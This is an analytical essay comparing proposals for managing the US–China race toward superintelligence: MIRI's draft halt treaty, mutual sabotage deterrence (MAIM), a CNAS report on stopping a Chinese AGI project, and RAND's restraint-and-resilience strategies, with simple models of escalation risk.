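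Barnett and Scher judge the risk of war to be high under Threat of Sabotage and low under an agreed halt, though the low rating presumably depends on states seldom having to enforce the halt. They also argue that threats of sabotage mainly address the fear of being dominated. If the United States and China somehow convinced each other that neither would use AI for conquest, both might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it. Barnett and Scher would therefore like states to replace the standoff with an "Off Switch", their name for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI development on demand.

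### How the draft treaty would treat violators

Six months later, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes the text of an example agreement for governments to negotiate over. In a talk about the work in progress, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, Scher named Yudkowsky and Soares's book as one of the project's core motivations.

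The main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. States would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve any run above $10^{22}$. Some existing models exceed the higher figure, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$. Further training of models that predate the treaty could use at most $10^{23}$.

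Owners would also have to keep any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips can perform about $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ operations a second. If they ran at half that speed, they would reach the banned level only after

$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.5 \times 1.6 \times 10^{16}} \approx 1.25 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds},$$

or about four years. Many small hidden clusters working together would be faster, so the draft also bans research into training methods that would make this possible.

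Better training methods would make the limit less effective even if everybody obeyed it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run of $10^{22}$ FLOP would produce a model as capable as one that takes $10^{24}$ FLOP today. They therefore propose restricting research into more efficient training and better AI chips, though they acknowledge that such restrictions are controversial and would normally be a bad idea.

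An Executive Council, consisting at first of only the United States and China, would rule on breaches. A state that suspected another would notify it and the Council. The suspect would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not settle the matter, the Council could order an inspection, and the suspect would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The accuser would not have to prove that anyone intended to build superintelligence, because the draft treats any unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to do so.

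If the Council found a breach, it could demand closer monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls "Protective Actions". These range from cyberattacks and the seizure of chips to military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, states would first try trade restrictions, measures against the violator's assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

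Any attack would have to be necessary and proportionate, and would have to stop once the threat was gone. The attacker could not use it to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker would also have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

The public statement would help the victim judge the attacker's aim, and inspectors could confirm that the attacker was itself keeping to the limit. Covert sabotage fits these rules badly, although the draft lets an attacker delay the statement for security reasons.

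The procedure would work best against smaller states. The Council decides by consensus, so China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block one of an American site. To avoid this deadlock, Scher and colleagues would let any member act alone if it has "credible evidence" of a breach. The Council would review the action afterwards, but an attacker with a seat could block a finding against itself. China and the United States, the two countries that matter most, would therefore end up judging each other, much as under MAIM, but they would have agreed numbers to judge by and inspectors in each other's data centres.

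A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but it would have to disable or hand over its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be attacked if it resumed dangerous work. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that the United States would lose its lead under it. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines and advance notice of large training runs.

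### A body that can switch projects off

Governments would have less reason to bomb a data centre if its chips could be disabled remotely. The draft allows for devices in AI chips that would let the Executive Council do this when it cannot verify what the chips are doing. The United States and China could each veto such a shutdown too.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures for states that fear a sudden withdrawal, though they left these out of the draft. The United States and China could install killswitches that let either permanently shut down the other's clusters. Chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. States could also put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left the agreement.

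A mutual killswitch would work against a great power because it needs no consensus. But either government could use it to cripple the other's AI services in an unrelated dispute, and hackers would have a strong incentive to try to seize it.

Under a scheme called multi-sovereign deterrence, an international organisation would hold most of the world's most advanced computing power in a few secure facilities. It would develop AI there within agreed limits and cut off anyone who broke them. Each participating state would also keep its own means of monitoring and stopping dangerous work, from shared off switches to an attack of its own in extreme cases. This is meant to let members stop the organisation if it abuses its control of most AI chips.

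France, Britain and other European states could press the larger powers to join by starting the organisation and announcing in advance what would lead them to intervene. The scheme would still need the United States and China to hand over most of their best chips, which is harder to agree to than having them monitored. If more states could halt a project, it would also be more likely that one of them would do so by mistake or for its own advantage.

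### States that never agreed

The main objection to enforcing a limit by force is that it could mean attacking states that never accepted the limit. One commenter on the reprint of Yudkowsky's article knew of no treaty that permits force against an outsider unless the outsider attacks a member first. Another reader thought the proposal went well beyond enforcing a treaty, because it would apply to any country that built AI above a certain level, whether or not that country had signed. The nuclear treaty that inspired much of MIRI's draft does not apply to countries that have not signed it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three acquired nuclear weapons.

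Yudkowsky concedes that an alliance threatening outsiders like this would be extraordinary. He cites Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. The commenter thought Israel had made the right decision but replied that the raid was unlawful and that no treaty had approved it.

The better reply is that if a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everybody, the state that builds it is endangering billions of people who have not consented either. Scher and colleagues invoke the right of self-defence, though it is disputed how far that right extends to a threat still in development. They compare the danger of a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to that of a mass nuclear exchange.

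Whether this justifies attacking a nuclear power depends partly on the odds. Suppose that leaving a data centre alone carries a chance $q$ of human extinction, and that destroying it would remove a share $s$ of that risk. Let $n$ be the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and $f$ the share of humanity that the war would kill. Counting only people alive today, the strike saves lives on average when

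$$sq > nf.$$

Yudkowsky would put $q$ close to one for a data centre about to produce superintelligence, so he would accept a large risk of war. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. If a strike halved that risk, and a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, the strike would be worthwhile as long as the chance of war was below 10%.

But the 10% figure covers future AI as a whole, and one data centre would account for only part of it. Developers have already trained models above the draft's limit without catastrophe, so a cluster slightly over the limit would probably carry a very small risk. The main reason to attack it would be to uphold the rule. Scher and colleagues defend a low limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. They also fear that if one country raced, others would follow.

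A government that rejected the premise would see only an attack on its territory, and it could reject the premise in good faith. A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven because it depends on three open questions.

Scher and colleagues would try to limit the number of countries outside the agreement. Members would sell AI chips only to other members, and only members could keep large clusters without facing a threat of force. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but has a disputed status, could declare itself bound by the agreement and admit inspectors, as it already does for its nuclear facilities. These incentives to join would matter least to a nuclear-armed state that could make its own chips.

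Even members could be bound by terms they had not agreed to, because the Executive Council could amend the treaty without a vote of the other members. A state that disliked the new terms could leave only by giving up its chips.

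## The case for stopping a rival from getting there first

Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop any state from bidding for dominance, and MIRI wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. A government with a narrower aim might continue its own AI programme and use sabotage only if a rival were about to overtake it.

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* considers how the United States might stop a rival from reaching AGI first. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the report on 27 August 2026. Stokes advised Joe Biden on national security when Biden was vice-president. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so a government that followed his reasoning might act earlier than one that waited for an intelligence recursion.

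Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether or when it will arrive. He asks what Washington and Beijing would do if both were pursuing AGI, if one were close to it, if only one had it, and if both had it. The options for stopping a rival matter most when one country is close to AGI or has it alone.

### A surprise breakthrough in China

Stokes worries that a Chinese company could make a "surprise technological breakthrough" that brings China to AGI first or nearly first. China might then use the system to develop new cyberweapons. Stokes thinks this is possible partly because China is strong in robotics.

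It would be surprising if a Chinese company reached AGI first. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a committee of Congress in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI but want to use AI as a general-purpose technology (Chan 2026). Stokes thinks AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that Chinese developers do not orient their work around it as Silicon Valley does, and perhaps never will. American laboratories also have far more chips, so a Chinese company that overtook them would probably have found a much better method, which it could keep even if it lost its data centres.

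Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant. AGI could affect the balance of power through economic growth, influence over information, new weapons, a loss of control, or political upheaval. In most of these cases a government would have to put the technology to use, and it would have to be more cost-effective than the alternatives, which Stokes thinks could sometimes prove unworkable. He also warns that AGI might emerge gradually or out of sight. Both points make an attack harder to justify, since Washington might not know that AGI had emerged and might misjudge the stakes.

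### The four options

Stokes's options run from diplomacy to bombing. He wants the US government to open channels on AI with China and with American allies, and to put AGI on the agenda. In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping told their officials to set up a channel for talks. Talking carries little danger of escalation, but if China were on the verge of AGI, it would want something in return for stopping. The obvious concession is a limit on American AI, which a US government determined to stay ahead would be least willing to accept.

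Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. He argues that China's own alleged theft of American intellectual property would justify this, though he adds that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been set up to collect technological secrets. Theft suits his scenario better than destruction, because if a Chinese company had pulled ahead with fewer chips than its American rivals, they could probably do more with its method than it could.

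The third option is to sabotage China's systems through infiltrators or cyberattacks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes's judgement that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to Dir.bg's *Съветник на Обама*, a Bulgarian news report, he reasons that states already partly accept cyberattacks as normal practice short of war. States do accept most spying and some disruption. But the losses they have tolerated were much smaller than the one Stokes has in mind, and China might respond differently if it thought AGI would decide its future.

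Stokes calls bombing the "most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation. It could mean hitting the data centres that train or run a Chinese AGI, or launching a preventive strike before China has one. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* quotes him as saying that conventional munitions can destroy a data centre. He accepts that bombing would cross a threshold that the United States and China have never crossed, and that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. Dir.bg complains that he does not work out how China would probably respond. If so, the omission is serious, because China's response would be the main drawback of an attack.

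An attack during training might delay AGI. Once training is finished, copies of the weights would probably survive an attack, so bombing could only reduce the number of chips available to run them.

The case for bombing requires several uncertain judgements to be right at once. Suppose American officials think it 50% likely that a reported Chinese breakthrough is real. If it is, they think it 50% likely that China could turn it into decisive power, and in that case 50% likely that bombing would prevent this. A strike would then have a one-in-eight chance of averting the danger, but it would risk war with a nuclear power in every case.

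### Preparing an attack and advising one

None of the report's nine recommendations is to attack China. The closest is an exercise in which officials would work out what might lead them to act against a Chinese AGI project, and how they would do it. Another is to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading models, so that officials have some warning. The rest include keeping American technology out of China's AI programme, offering other countries alternatives to Chinese systems, and cushioning the effects of AGI on society.

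Several news reports described Stokes's position imprecisely. TechRadar reported in its headline that he told the United States to bomb Chinese data centres, and in the article that he thinks AGI is inevitable, though he only assumes this for the sake of argument. Azernews came closer, reporting that he wants agencies such as the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency to assess what intelligence would justify aggressive measures.

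An exercise of this kind could make an attack less likely. Officials might discover that they could not identify the right sites, or that an attack would cause too short a delay to justify the danger, and it is better to learn this before a crisis. But armed forces find it easier to recommend an option they have already prepared, and China may take the preparations as evidence of intent, particularly if it learns of the military plans but not of the doubts about them.

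Stokes also favours talks with China. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of the think tank's work, lists an article in which he and his colleague Daniel Remler urge Trump to discuss military AI with Xi and agree on measures to prevent accidents. The think tank does not consistently favour force either. A commentary that CNAS (2025) promoted in December 2025 placed military pre-emption at one extreme of the debate and recommended humility because nobody knows whether AGI is possible.

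### What the threat would ask of China

If Washington openly threatened to use these options, it would be asking more of China than MAIM does. Under MAIM, a state that holds back can expect its rivals to hold back too. But if the United States only wants to stay ahead, China would have to let it win to avoid an attack.

Let $D$ be what China expects to lose if the United States gets there first and dominates it, $H$ the further harm from an American attack, and $s$ the chance that the attack stops the Chinese project. Assume that China loses nothing if its project survives. China then does better by giving up only if

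$$s(D+H) > D.$$

If the attack had an 80% chance of success, it would have to do extra harm worth more than a quarter of $D$. At 50%, the extra harm would have to be greater than that of domination itself. A cyberattack is unlikely to do that much harm, so the United States would have to rely on stopping the project or on threatening something far worse. If the United States offered to stop its own project too, China would no longer lose $D$ by giving up, and a much milder threat might be enough.

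### Harden, conceal and retaliate

A state that wants to come first also has to protect its own project. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could refuse to accept MAIM by hardening its AI projects, hiding their progress, and committing in advance to massive retaliation if anyone sabotaged them.

Concealment would leave the rival unsure where and when to strike, and how the United States might respond. The United States would also promise to retaliate, so even a successful attack would bring the rival serious harm. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 already allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese leader considering disabling an American data centre would have to weigh that possibility.

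Current norms would also favour the defender. Wildeford and Delaney observe that people regard training AI as legitimate business and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. Public opinion would therefore favour a government that promised to punish an attack over one that threatened to attack, unless the latter could persuade others that a training run was an act of aggression.

The attraction of this alternative to MAIM is that it would keep the United States' chance of a decisive victory. MAIM might freeze the present balance of power, and Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States would then give up the opportunity to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic. Negotiating under the threat of Chinese sabotage could also look like giving in to blackmail. They call the alternative "risky" and do not endorse it, but they argue that it isn't obviously riskier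 than MAIM without clear red lines or agreed escalation ladders.

That comparison is fair, but it compares the strategy with a poor version of MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want agreed escalation ladders and inspections, and neither would be possible if the United States concealed its projects. Concealment could also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. If China cannot tell whether an American project is weeks or years from success, it may decide that waiting is too dangerous.

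Hardening has a similar drawback. A reader who replied to the essay argued that stealing model weights is a kind of maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between the two states. It is also one of the least violent kinds, so a leader that made theft impossible would leave its rival to choose between falling behind and doing damage.

The threat of retaliation also has to be believable. A president might respond with force to missiles on American soil, but it is harder to believe that one would start a war over a spoiled training run, especially if engineers could not rule out an ordinary fault. A promise of massive retaliation therefore protects best against bombing and worst against covert sabotage. Stokes thinks covert sabotage is also the option least likely to bring a large response when America uses it.

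### How people in China responded

Global Times, a state-run newspaper, published an opinion piece on Stokes's report in early September. It called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and warned that both countries are nuclear powers. The piece focused more on the report's links to government than on its argument. Kurt Campbell, who helped to found CNAS, later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy in the White House, and ideas from such think tanks can become official policy when their staff join the government.

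The Global Times piece also treats Stokes unfairly when it presents one of his remarks as a confession that he wanted to influence policy from the start. He had said that policymakers should "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", as an earlier generation did with nuclear weapons. The piece deserves more attention for its broader warning that nobody's infrastructure is safe if any country may label another's supercomputers, chip factories or power grids a strategic threat. It concludes that countries need to cooperate openly on AI.

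The Chinese news report *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (Guancha, 2026) calls the idea utterly reckless in its headline and objects that a technology that does not yet exist has become a reason to attack civilian sites. Neither Guancha nor Global Times speaks for the Chinese government, although the authorities control what Global Times prints.

The nearest official statement came six months earlier and concerned press reports that the Pentagon was discussing with AI companies how to search Chinese power grids and other networks automatically for weaknesses. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Mao Ning called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. *Beijing expresses concerns over US plan to partner with AI firms* (Zhao, 2026) reports that China also promised "all necessary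 measures" to protect its networks. Governments use that phrase freely, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to an attack, but the statement does show that Beijing objects publicly even to preparations for one.

Chinese scholars have mostly argued for cooperation. In June 2026 researchers at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) published a collection of essays on AI in Chinese and English. In the English edition, Tsinghua CISS argues that instability from AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological research or autonomous weapons in one country can quickly spread to others, so no government can manage it alone. According to the Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since October 2019.

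Tsinghua CISS also follows the argument about sabotage. Its digest of foreign research, *CISS海外信息专报* (2026), summarised a RAND paper by Philip Root, a former official of the Pentagon's research agency, less than two weeks after it was published. Root models the race to AGI as a game with several stages. In his model, cooperation would serve both countries best, but each has reason to sabotage the other. He thinks they will avoid this outcome only if each recognises that misuse, loss of control or the spread of AGI could destroy them both. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that he didn't think China was paying attention to MAIM. By June 2026 some Chinese specialists evidently were, but a digest entry does not show that Chinese leaders accept the idea or plan to act on it.

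### The same argument made in Beijing

TechRadar asks whether, if fear of a Chinese AGI could justify bombing Chinese data centres, fear of an American one would justify China in bombing American data centres. The objection is stronger because the United States is already ahead, whereas Stokes has to imagine China taking the lead unexpectedly.

Legal opinion may have made the problem worse for milder forms of sabotage. *Attacking Big Data*, a Lieber Institute analysis of American cyber sabotage against Chinese data, says that data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) is unlikely to count legally as a use of force. If this is right, the same would be true if China poisoned an American laboratory's data.

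The best reply is that Stokes is advising one government about its interests, not proposing a rule for all of them. China will decide whether to attack American data centres based on its own interests, whatever an American think tank publishes. On this view, Washington gains nothing by refusing to plan and should deal with the Chinese threat through hardening and retaliation. Some Americans would add that a democracy, unlike a one-party state, can be trusted with AGI, but even if they are right, that gives Beijing no reason to hold back.

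This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the country with the most data centres still has the most to lose if attacking them becomes normal. The largest American site draws about six times as much power as Huawei's at Horinger, and many American businesses and public services depend on similar sites.

The barrier to attacking data centres is already weaker than it was. The Intercept (2026) described Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026 as the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centres in military history. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran two days after Iran's strikes were reported. An American strike to stop Chinese research would extend the practice from wartime to peacetime, and China could cite it as a precedent when the United States next announced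 a breakthrough.

Washington could avoid the problem by attacking only those who refused limits that it observed itself. China could apply the same rule without endangering an American project that kept to the limits. But the United States would have to give up trying to be first, which was the purpose of the sabotage.

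## The case for restraint and resilience instead of sabotage

In March 2025, days after Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr replied with the commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They doubted that MAIM would work and thought that preparing for it could cause a conflict. Mueller and Mazarr have since developed an alternative in which states leave one another's AI projects alone and make themselves harder to hurt.

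Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates the commentary's objections. The United States and China each have hundreds of sites that matter to AI, and neither could hit all of the other's without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because no obvious threshold marks the moment to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack, so the threat might encourage a state to race faster.

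The point about hundreds of sites holds only if an attacker has to disable a whole industry. Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop only the project that threatens to upset the balance of power, and they rely on the "relative ease" of sabotaging it. A single project might occupy only a few sites.

The commentary is mainly concerned with how MAIM would affect relations between the two countries in the meantime. It warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each would watch the other's laboratories with "an intensity verging on paranoia". A government that wants to be able to disable a project at short notice has to prepare long beforehand. Its rival would probably discover some of the preparations but could not tell whether an attack was imminent or would never come.

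### Mazarr's mutual restraint

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in "a thousand incremental steps", and much sooner in some fields than in others. Biology and strategic decision-making involve so many interacting causes that greater intelligence may not bring quick results. It also takes time to validate new discoveries and manufacture new weapons. If he is right, no single advance will give one country lasting power over the rest, so no rival will have to choose between attacking and submitting.

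He is more worried about a series of smaller disasters. Terrorists might use AI to design a lethal pathogen, hackers might use it to disable critical infrastructure, or a model might cause serious harm without being instructed to. Few of these dangers would come from a great power, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent them.

An intelligence recursion would be the kind of sudden threshold that Mazarr thinks unlikely. He admits that such a threshold could change everything, and that leaders who merely believed in one might act rashly. But he says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not currently see a decisive defeat approaching. They regard AI as a gradual competition in which using models matters as much as building the best ones. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Americans should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to AI's strategic importance as American analysts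 are. Both claims could be true, since an analyst can think AI very important without expecting it to give one country a decisive victory.

Under Mazarr's proposal, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes pre-emptively. Washington could make the promise official doctrine and be more open about its military posture.

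He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. They could show good faith by working together against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States could also avoid using new AI-based capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate other countries. Such restraint would be more convincing than a statement because it requires a sacrifice.

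However, nobody could verify a promise not to attack, because the tools for sabotaging a data centre look much like the tools for spying on one, and both governments would go on spying. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and many American officials still doubt it. A promise about AI would probably raise the same doubts, so each country would want protection in case the other broke its word.

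The rest of the proposal supplies that protection. The United States would learn as much as it could about foreign AI programmes and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Above all, it would become more resilient. It would disperse, conceal and defend parts of its AI infrastructure and build spare capacity. Beyond the AI industry, it would improve cybersecurity, prepare for disasters and practise running essential services with damaged systems.

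Some of these measures conflict. Each government would try to see everything in the other's programme while hiding parts of its own, and concealment does not reassure a rival. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when neither side knows how close the other is to AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer. Her paper appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania. If she is right, states should prefer spare capacity and stronger defences to secrecy.

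Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making striking first the means of keeping order. He wants each country to be able to retaliate whatever its rival's AI can do. On this view, the main things to protect are the government, armed forces and essential services, because a country needs them to retaliate, while it could still do so after losing a data centre.

### The AGI Rideout strategy

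*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws more on the Cold War. In nuclear planning, a force that can "ride out" an attack can survive it and still respond, so its commanders don't have to fire at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to be able to ride out the arrival of AGI in a similar way.

Advocates of restraint and resilience think an all-out race is a serious danger to the United States, and that it is driven by the belief that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They don't assume that the United States will win the race or that anyone will pause it.

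The strategy has two main tasks. The first is to make the American AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would not interrupt progress for long and a rival would have less reason to try one. The second is to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, which may change quickly and could tempt the adversary into aggression. Whatever course AI takes, the government would prioritise avoiding disaster and keeping its later options open.

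*Rideout* also rejects sabotage as a policy. According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a blog review of the strategy, *Rideout* holds that large preventive attacks on AI infrastructure could trigger catastrophic escalation. The review criticises *Rideout* for never settling on a definition of AGI. This is a smaller problem for Frelinger and Mueller than it would be for MAIM's supporters, because a state can build spare capacity and better defences without knowing where the threshold is, but it can't plan to attack at that threshold.

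Mueller, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, also warns that a preventive attack the victim could trace might convince it that the attacker was preparing for war. Even a secret operation could come to light or escalate, so he advises governments against such attacks unless they are confident it is worthwhile and are ready for the consequences.

He also thinks China might not want to attack. It might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then copy their work and put the technology to better use. In that case, sabotage would be counterproductive and espionage would be very valuable. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private laboratory.

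If a rival wanted to attack, a government could protect its projects, threaten retaliation, or make peace more attractive. Mueller points out that an advantage of protection is that it doesn't depend on the rival believing a threat or promise, because the defences are already there when the rival decides. But the defender pays most of the cost in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected.

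Protection is also a weak deterrent to cheap attacks. If a hacking attempt costs almost nothing and the attacker expects no punishment, even a very small chance of success makes it worthwhile. Resilience therefore deters bombing, which is always expensive, better than it deters hacking.

A threat to retaliate would give a state more to lose by hacking, but threatening only the attacker's own AI might not deter it. Mueller notes that a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI programme to take out a rival's more advanced one. A government might have to threaten something more valuable, but that threat would be less believable in response to a minor attack.

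The United States could instead make peace more attractive. Mueller recalls that Japan went to war in 1941, disastrously, partly because its leaders saw no acceptable alternative. Chinese leaders might feel the same if they were about to lose the AI race decisively. He suggests technology exchanges between American and Chinese companies, or openness that would ease fears of American domination. Such rewards work best when they continue for as long as both sides behave well. They could also make China better at AI, which many in Washington would find unacceptable.

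A rival would most fear weapons that could destroy its nuclear forces. In Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI probably wouldn't make any state highly confident that it could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Even against a near-perfect missile shield, that power could deliver a bomb in other ways, such as smuggling it into the country or releasing an undersea drone near a port. If he is right, survivable nuclear forces are one of the most useful forms of resilience, though countries without nuclear weapons would still be exposed.

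Resilience takes time to build. Mueller wrote in September 2025 that he did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and that countries would then need more than a few years to integrate it into their economies and armed forces. If AGI came much sooner, a government might still be building its defences when a crisis began. Private companies own most of the American AI industry, and Mueller expects them to resist measures that make them less efficient.

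A third RAND paper, Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), gives them a commercial reason to accept some of the cost. Jackson measures success by a country's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex systems inevitably have accidents, and argues that even a modest advantage in resilience could grow into a decisive one.

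For example, suppose AI added 5% a year to one country's output, but accidents and misuse took away 2%. A more cautious country might gain 4.5% and lose only 1%. If the two started level, the cautious country's output would be about 10% larger after twenty years. This is a good argument for resilience if the race goes on for decades, but it will do little to persuade anyone who thinks the first country to build superintelligence will end the competition.

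### Whether protection prevents an attack or makes it worse

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain vulnerable so that nobody dares to race, while *Rideout* calls for making them less vulnerable. "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure," Mueller writes in Kreps and colleagues.

The two aims conflict even over where to put a data centre. Mueller mentions placing likely targets near civilians as one way to make a threat of retaliation more believable, since an attack there would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks wants remote sites so that an attack would be less likely to escalate.

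The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain how better protection could make the standoff more dangerous. A leading AI project might use large numbers of AI systems to find and repair flaws in its software, and better surveillance to keep out spies and saboteurs. A rival that could no longer interfere covertly would have only missiles left. They also imagine a state that wrongly believes its opponent is training a very advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has begun to hide its work. To keep its threat to attack believable, the state might fire on the site and risk nuclear war.

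Even imperfect protection could have this effect. A country with weak cyber forces could lose its milder options while stronger countries still had theirs. A country that could still break into a project but do little damage might also turn to missiles.

The RAND paper argues that resilience gives a rival less reason to attack. Attacking a project that can recover quickly risks war for little gain. A rival that is itself resilient also has less to lose by waiting.

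Both effects fit the earlier calculation of when sabotage is worthwhile. Protecting the leader's project reduces the chance that sabotage would stop it. If missiles are the only remaining means of attack, the consequences of attacking become worse for the rival. The rival can also strengthen its own defences and nuclear forces so that it would lose less from being dominated. All three changes make an attack less likely.

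But a rarer attack could still be worse. Let $a_e$ be the chance that a rival attacks an exposed project, and $w_e$ the chance that such an attack leads to nuclear war. Let $a_p$ and $w_p$ be the same chances for a protected project. Protection reduces the risk of nuclear war when

$$a_p w_p < a_e w_e.$$

To take invented figures, if an exposed project had a 40% chance of suffering a cyberattack, and such an attack had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, the overall risk of nuclear war would be 0.8%. If protecting the project left missiles as the rival's only means of attack, and a missile attack had a 20% chance of leading to nuclear war, protection would reduce the risk only if it brought the chance of an attack below 4%. Both sides could therefore be right about how a rival would behave and still disagree about which policy is safer.

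The kind of protection also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry about a single data centre with excellent cybersecurity, because missiles could still destroy it. Spreading the work across many sites would make missiles less useful too. A rival that wanted to stop the project would then have to threaten something other than AI, or give up.

Mueller says that many resilience measures pose little or no threat to others. That is certainly true of backup power for hospitals, but less so of protecting model weights from theft. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state can hardly gain an enormous lead while rivals can steal its models. If theft became impossible, the lead could grow, and so would rivals' fear of domination.

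Mueller notes that deliberately keeping the American AI industry easy to attack would also be difficult, both physically and politically, because it is large, has many duplicate parts and belongs to several private companies. Vulnerability would reassure China only if China believed it could do enough damage to stop the United States from misusing AI. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, think the largest projects are already vulnerable enough.

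That may not last. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites to eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so they think MAIM could slow AI but not stop it permanently. This favours the RAND approach in the long run, since a state that relied on its rivals' vulnerability would need other protection once that vulnerability disappeared. But MAIM might delay AI by several years, which *Rideout* does not try to do.

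### If the danger comes from the race

Hendrycks and Khoja blame the danger of war on the AI race, not on MAIM. On that view, a government that had promised not to attack would probably break its promise if it expected a rival to dominate it within weeks. It might do so in a panic, with no agreed limits on how far to go.

The RAND researchers could accept much of this and still try to make the race less frightening. In Kreps and colleagues, Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces if its rival is insecure about falling behind. MAIM, by contrast, depends on rivals being alarmed. Mueller recognises that Washington has little control over what is said about AGI. Companies and individuals seeking investment have a strong reason to promise that it will be revolutionary, and Chinese officials can read those promises.

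Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that a race would make nuclear escalation more likely too, and they cannot say whether the danger would be greater in a race or under MAIM. Deterrence might give researchers more time to make AI safe, but it might also encourage each state to build AI that seeks power over its enemies. They therefore leave open whether states should pursue deterrence, and they put more hope in cooperation, with agreed rules, verification and penalties for cheating.

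Their case for cooperation rests partly on a simple game between two states. Each gets 5 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let $q$ be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then the better choice when

$$5q > 3q + (1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is more than one third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of the scores matters, so the exact fraction means little. The game does show why resilience might help cooperation. If it raised the score of a state that held back alone from 0 to 0.5, that state would need only a 20% chance that the other would do the same. A country that can survive being wrong about its rival can afford to trust it a little more.

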